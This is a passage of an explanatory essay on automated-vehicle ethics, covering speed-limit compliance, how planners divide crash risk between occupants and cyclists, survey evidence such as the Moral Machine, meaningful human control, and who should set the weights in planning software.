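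At 60 km/h, the model driver travels about 19 metres before starting to brake, and engineers can test a car against that distance. But the model driver's reaction time doesn't help them decide how long a careful and competent driver would wait behind a delivery van. Regulation 157 also requires systems to obey local traffic rules, which raises the problem of conflicting rules again.

### Obey, make exceptions or keep up with traffic?

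European regulators are debating whether a Level 2 car may break the speed limit. Tesla wants an exemption from UN rules so its cars can exceed the limit to match surrounding traffic. The evidence in Tesla's *Article 39* includes 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which its system exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median vehicle around it.

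This shows that the system usually keeps up with traffic rather than leading it, but not that keeping up is safer than obeying the limit. A direct test would compare crashes and near misses on the same roads when the car matches traffic and when it obeys the limit. A reasonable argument for matching traffic on a motorway is that a much slower car forces others to brake or change lanes. The argument is weak near a school, where the people most at risk are on foot.

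Tesla also argues that its neural network learns from good human driving and doesn't fit regulations written for systems that follow fixed rules. This makes the conflict harder to resolve, because many otherwise good drivers speed, and a network that imitates them can learn to speed without anyone programming it to. But Tesla already varies the car's maximum speed by profile, so the company can evidently adjust what the network has learned.

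Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’* reports that the Swedish Transport Administration opposes any speeding by automated systems, arguing that letting them routinely exceed limits could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. As automated cars become common, they will make up more of the traffic that other cars match. If they all copy drivers who go 10% over the limit, they will help keep traffic at that speed, whereas enough law-abiding cars could slow everyone down.

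Tesla has accepted a compromise in Europe. Its drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but an update has cut the maximum to 10% and resets the offset at the start of every trip, according to Lautier in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*. The Dutch regulator confirmed in early November 2026 that it had approved the change. A vote on EU-wide approval will take place in December at the earliest.

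The smaller offset makes a large difference in towns. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a car in a 30 km/h zone has 2.25 times as much energy at 45 km/h as at the limit, but only 1.21 times as much at 33 km/h. Even a 10% offset saves drivers little time, only about 65 seconds on a 20 km motorway trip at 110 km/h instead of 100.

Strictly obeying the speed limit therefore seems the best policy, at least in towns. A slower car may annoy the people behind it, but they can usually follow it safely. The case is less clear on motorways, because the IIHS data showing fewer rear-end collisions came mostly from slower streets. If regulators allow a margin above the limit there, they should set it themselves from crash data, instead of leaving it to each company or driver.

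The delivery van is different, because obeying the rule can block a street without making anyone safer. An exception makes sense if its conditions are narrow enough to test, and legislators could write it into the law, as Britain has done. Until they do, companies should publish which rules their cars may break and under what conditions. A police officer who sees a driverless car cross a double line would then know whether its maker intended it to.

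## Whose safety should the car put first when interests conflict?

Even when a car obeys every traffic rule, how it drives affects who bears the danger. Traffic law usually allows a range of speeds and several positions within a lane, and each combination exposes the people inside and outside the car to different risks.

### How lane position and speed divide risk

Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist riding on the right side of a one-way street and a stone wall on the left. Steering left gives the cyclist more room but brings the car closer to the wall. The table shows the expected number of serious injuries in 100 million such passes, with one person in the car. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

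| Path | Occupant | Cyclist | Total | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Close to the wall | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| In the middle | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |

A planner that minimises the occupant's risk passes close to the cyclist. One that minimises total risk passes close to the wall, and one that minimises the largest individual risk takes the middle path.

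Nobody would notice the difference in a single pass. But if a fleet made 500 million passes a year, driving close to the cyclist would injure about 5 occupants and 30 cyclists. Driving close to the wall would injure 15 occupants and 10 cyclists, and the middle path would injure 13 of each.

Minimising total risk leads to the fewest injuries, but it makes the cyclist's safety depend on how many people are in the car. With three occupants, the total risk becomes 9 if the car drives close to the cyclist, 10.4 in the middle and 11 close to the wall, so the car passes close to the cyclist.

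Minimising the largest individual risk prevents that, because it doesn't let several people's small risks outweigh one person's large one. However, the middle path injures three more cyclists a year than driving close to the wall, to spare two occupants. That seems unfair if we think responsibility matters, because the car creates most of the danger and the cyclist very little. But a passenger who can't cycle or drive may have had little choice about travelling by car, and didn't choose its path.

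The car's speed also affects how risk is distributed. Driving one kilometre at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves the occupants 48 seconds, but much of the added danger falls on people outside the car. Waiting behind the cyclist until the street widens would avoid the risks of passing there but delay the occupants, so the conflict is sometimes between one person's safety and another's time.

### Estimating risk from each road user's viewpoint

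Planners that minimise risk usually calculate it only from the car's perspective. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that this can leave others worse off, because the same encounter may carry different risks for each party.

They give two reasons. A collision between a car and a cyclist usually hurts the cyclist much more. Two road users may also know different amounts about each other. For example, a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have tracked that driver throughout, while the driver did not know the car was there.

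In their planner, risk is the expected severity of a collision. To estimate the car's risk, the planner predicts where another road user might be over the next two seconds, with a probability for each position, and multiplies the chance of each collision by its severity for the car. To estimate the other person's risk, it reverses the roles and assumes that the person expects the car to follow its planned path on average, but is somewhat uncertain about where it will actually be.

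The planner can then use any of three risk costs. Leaving out the discounting over time and a scaling weight, they are

egoistic cost = average of the car's risk from each road user

altruistic cost = average of each road user's risk from the car

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

It adds the chosen cost to penalties for straying from the intended route and speed. At the stone wall, the collective costs are 3.5, 2.5 and 2.6, so the car passes close to the wall. Because the collective cost is the total risk divided by a constant, it has the same weakness as any total. It also counts vehicles rather than people, so a full bus counts once unless the severity estimate allows for its passengers.

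The researchers tested the planner in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 from recorded American motorway traffic. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, where they set other road users' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high.

The collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic version, and reduced the average risk for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. At the T-junctions, the car covered at most about 1.2% less distance with the collective version than with the egoistic one. The altruistic version produced the highest overall risk because it put the car in much more danger without making others consistently safer than the collective version did.

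The collective car wasn't always more cautious. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, and waited for a larger gap when it was moderate or high. This is another reason for cars to move in ways that people can easily interpret.

However, these percentages describe the planner's own estimates of risk, not injuries. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so a startled driver couldn't swerve. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because models that predict it are still in early development. A real car would have to infer what each driver has noticed, and if it wrongly inferred that a driver had seen it, it might cut in front of them.

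### Combining several principles of fairness

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a planner that combines five principles: minimising overall risk, prioritising the worst-off, treating people equally, accounting for responsibility, and setting a maximum acceptable risk. They describe it as the first such planner to follow the 20 recommendations of a European Commission expert group and work in many kinds of traffic.

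A simplified formula, which is not the one in their planner, shows how such principles interact:

cost = total risk + b × largest risk + c × difference between the risks

Here b is the priority given to the worst-off person and c is the weight on equality. If both are 0, the car passes close to the wall. It takes the middle path instead if b rises above 0.5 while c stays at 0, or if c rises above 0.2 while b stays at 0.

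Responsibility can reverse this. Suppose the engineers count the cyclist's risk double because the car creates the danger, and set b at 1 and c at 0. The cost is then 7 + 4 = 11 for driving close to the wall and 7.8 + 5.2 = 13 for the middle path. A maximum acceptable risk acts as a limit instead of a weight. If nobody may face a risk above 2.5, the car can't take any of the three paths and has to wait.

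*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objects, as Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise it, that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict. In the stone wall example, minimising the total and protecting the worst-off lead to different paths. Weights can settle the conflict, but the principles don't determine what the weights should be.

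Tolksdorf and colleagues add that Geisslinger and colleagues estimate risk only from the car's viewpoint, so their planner may divide risk less fairly than it appears to. The two approaches are compatible, because a planner could estimate each person's risk separately, as Tolksdorf and colleagues do, and then apply principles beyond simply adding up the risks.

### What people say they want

Public opinion is one possible source for the missing weights. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In one, 76% of 182 participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

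But people were less keen to ride in such a car, especially with a family member. When another survey asked how likely people were to buy a self-driving car, the median answer was 59 out of 100 without regulation, and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths. The researchers called this a social dilemma, because people approve of others buying cars that sacrifice passengers but would rather buy one that protects its passengers. They warned that a rule meant to save lives could increase deaths if it put people off buying safer cars.

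The surveys recorded stated intentions in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. People now take driverless taxis without asking how the software would weigh their life against a pedestrian's, so the effect on demand may be smaller than the surveys suggest. But a company that sells rides still has a commercial reason to favour its passengers over a cyclist who isn't its customer.

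*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) collected opinions on a much larger scale, with almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website worked through sets of 13 dilemmas. In each one, a car couldn't stop, and the visitor chose who should die. The dilemmas varied features such as the number of people, their age, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were in the car or on the road.

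The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was much weaker. Answers also varied between groups of countries. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a group that included many Asian countries. The participants were volunteers, many of them young men, so their 40 million decisions aren't representative of any country's opinion.

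### Do dilemmas misrepresent driving?

Many researchers think such dilemmas are a poor guide to designing cars. Like the trolley problem in philosophy, in which someone must choose between deaths, they offer two options with certain outcomes. A real car's planning software compares many paths with small, uncertain risks, and the car can usually brake. The software also can't reliably identify the age or social status of the people around the car. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) accept this criticism in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* and study routine situations instead.

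Defenders of the dilemmas can reply that simplified cases isolate a value, as a laboratory experiment isolates a cause. The conflict between groups is also real across a fleet. In the stone-wall example, if cars pass close to the cyclist rather than close to the wall, about 20 more cyclists and 10 fewer occupants are injured every year, although no single car ever has to choose between two people's lives.

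That reply justifies asking how to weigh cyclists' safety against occupants', but it doesn't justify using answers about certain death to set lane positions. Someone who would save ten pedestrians even if one passenger died has not said how much delay a passenger should accept to reduce a cyclist's risk slightly. Surveys would be more useful if they described ordinary manoeuvres, gave realistic risks, and asked the same people to answer both as a passenger and as a cyclist.

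### Meaningful human control

Another approach, meaningful human control, starts from people's reasons. It came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, where people worried that a machine might kill someone and leave nobody responsible. Its tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, and its tracing condition requires that responsibility for an outcome lead back to a person who understood the system and their own role.

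This differs from having someone at the wheel. A driver asleep in a Level 2 car is legally in charge, but the car isn't responding to any of their reasons. A driverless taxi could satisfy the tracking condition on a trip where nobody touches the controls. But if it waits behind a delivery van when the oncoming lane is clear, it obeys the centre line without responding to the reason for it, which is to prevent head-on crashes.

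Tracing is harder to establish. In the Austin school-bus case, the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, but someone else had decided that the assistant's answer could override the car's decision to stop. Simulator experiments in Suryana's Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), showed that driving data could capture some aspects of tracking but could not establish tracing. Suryana treats meaningful human control as a principle to guide design and doubts that anyone will ever be able to say a system has fully achieved it.

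### Eighteen experts and a slow cyclist

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles to find out which reasons a car should respond to. Twelve were from universities and six from industry, and their fields included motion planning, psychology, ethics and law.

The interviews produced 13 kinds of reason. Six concern how the car treats others: safety, fairness, obeying the law, behaving in ways people find acceptable, adapting to local customs and communicating with other road users. Four concern the trip: efficiency, comfort, public acceptance and environmental harm. The remaining three concern supervising the system: constant monitoring of the road, the driver's readiness to intervene and clear warnings before a takeover.

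The researchers then showed the experts a video of an automated car behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. The cyclist was going at half the car's speed, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. Most experts who said the car would stay behind the cyclist cited the law or safety. Several said it should overtake, and mentioned traffic flow, the passenger's frustration and the stress for a cyclist with a car close behind. Only one expert, the sole specialist in law, said it should stay behind.

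The researchers asked experts what the car would do, but some also said what it should do. The experts also made different assumptions about the law and about whether a driver could take over. Their answers therefore don't show that nearly all experts favour crossing the line.

The researchers derive three guidelines from these answers. A car should always put safety first. When strictly obeying the law interferes with aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should take the practical option if safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law should remain the default, with only carefully limited exceptions.

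The guidelines give a sensible order of priority but leave much undecided. Some experts cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, while others cited it as a reason to overtake. "Fully maintained" is also too strict if it means no added risk, because overtaking always adds some and, as one expert pointed out, a car that accepted no risk might never move.

### Turning reasons into scores

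Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turn the cyclist case into a calculation. They give each path a score from 0 to 1 for each of three parties: a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to avoid delay, and a cyclist who wants space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. The overall score is

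score = balance × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

The weights add up to 1. The balance factor is highest when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if anyone's weight is 0, to discourage designers from ignoring anyone.

The simulated car could stay behind the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which option scored highest. Giving the cyclist enough extra weight favoured the large gap, and giving the policymaker enough extra weight favoured staying behind.

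The shapes of the scores help explain why the cyclist got the closest pass despite having an equal say. The policymaker's score falls with distance over the line, as exp(−0.2 × metres), and the driver's falls with waiting time beyond a set limit, as exp(−0.2 × seconds). One metre over the line therefore lowers the policymaker's score as much as one second of extra waiting lowers the driver's, to about 0.82. After five extra seconds, the driver's score is down to 0.37. By setting these rates, the designers made a value judgement about how a metre over the line compares with a second of waiting, before anyone chose a weight.

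The balance factor doesn't correct this. For any one set of weights, it multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it can't change which path scores best. A minimum passing distance would protect the cyclist more reliably by ruling out paths that pass too close before they are scored.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, a companion paper by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), uses similar scores as an alarm. If any party's score falls below a threshold, the car looks for a new path. With a threshold of 0.7, an impatient driver would trigger the alarm about 1.8 seconds after reaching the waiting limit. This seems a better use of these rough numbers, because a low score prompts the car to reconsider its path and separate safety limits can still rule out a dangerous one.

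Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which weights are right. They tested it in one simulated scene with one cyclist and no oncoming traffic, and haven't yet asked real cyclists or drivers whether the scores match what they care about.

### Interests that nobody at the scene voices

A planner could correctly weigh the interests of everyone near the car and still leave out people farther away whom its choices affect. Suppose passengers ask for 2 seconds of time headway instead of 1.2, and every car on a busy motorway complies. Ignoring the cars' length, a lane's capacity falls from 3,600 / 1.2 = 3,000 cars an hour to 3,600 / 2 = 1,800. The longer gap may well be worth it for safety, but it delays people queuing several junctions back, who have no say in the choice.

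Empty cars create a similar problem. A driverless taxi waiting for its next customer has nobody aboard who minds delay, so circling the block may cost the company less than parking. If the circling taxi adds 2 seconds to the trips of 300 people in an hour (also illustrative), they lose ten minutes in total. Each person's loss is too small to complain about, and none of them could tell which car caused it.

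Access to streets is harder to express as a number. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop for them, they may cross wherever they like, and traffic may become very slow. A city could welcome that and give pedestrians more of the street, or put up fences to keep cars moving. *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (Gilbert, 2021) describes a precedent from about a century ago, when the idea of a "jaywalker" appeared only after cars had changed how roads worked.

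Gilbert argues that developing self-driving cars is closer to politics than to driving. On this view, focusing on the trolley problem overlooks the main purpose of driving, which is to connect people to work, shops and each other. Engineers can't define a fair street in advance and then optimise for it, because the cars will change what people do there. Designers, transport planners and public commissions need to keep revising their decisions about what is fair as they see the cars' effects.

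A planner needs numbers today, and public deliberation is slow. But the planner doesn't have to account for every public interest. A city can charge companies for each mile their cars drive empty, limit the number of cars in the centre, or ban pick-ups in cycle lanes. The company then has a reason to reduce congestion even if the car's objective function contains no term for it.

### Should the public vote on the weights?

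There is a good case for asking the public. Everyone who uses a street bears some of the risk, whereas a few engineers, or 18 experts, may share assumptions that most people would reject. People may also accept a rule more readily if they helped make it.

But adding up preferences has serious problems. Suppose 900 of a town's 1,000 voters usually drive or ride in cars and the other 100 cycle, and everyone votes for the path that is safest for them. The path close to the cyclist wins by 900 votes to 100, although it injures the most people. The result also depends on which question people are asked. In the social dilemma surveys, the same public favoured one kind of car as citizens and another as buyers, and no method of counting votes can determine which answer should apply.

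Some majority preferences may also be unacceptable as rules. Participants in the Moral Machine tended to favour the young. In 2017, however, an ethics commission appointed by the German government rejected any distinction by age or other personal features in unavoidable accidents, a rule that protects people to whom the majority would give lower priority.

Institutions can also make bad decisions. A regulator may depend on companies for its data, or defer too much to whoever lobbies hardest. But if it publishes its rules and reasons, people can challenge them in court or vote out the politicians responsible. They can't do that when a weight hidden in a company's software, or an average of anonymous clicks, sets the car's priorities.

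Public institutions should probably set the limits, such as a minimum passing distance and a maximum risk for people outside the car, after consulting the people who bear the risks. Cyclists, disabled people and residents should have a say that doesn't depend on their numbers. Companies could then compete on comfort and speed within those limits.

Regulators would also need to check how cars divide risk in practice. The overall crash rate can fall while cyclists' injuries rise, so companies should report injuries and near misses separately for occupants, cyclists, pedestrians and people in other vehicles. They should also report how closely their cars pass cyclists, because crash counts don't show this.
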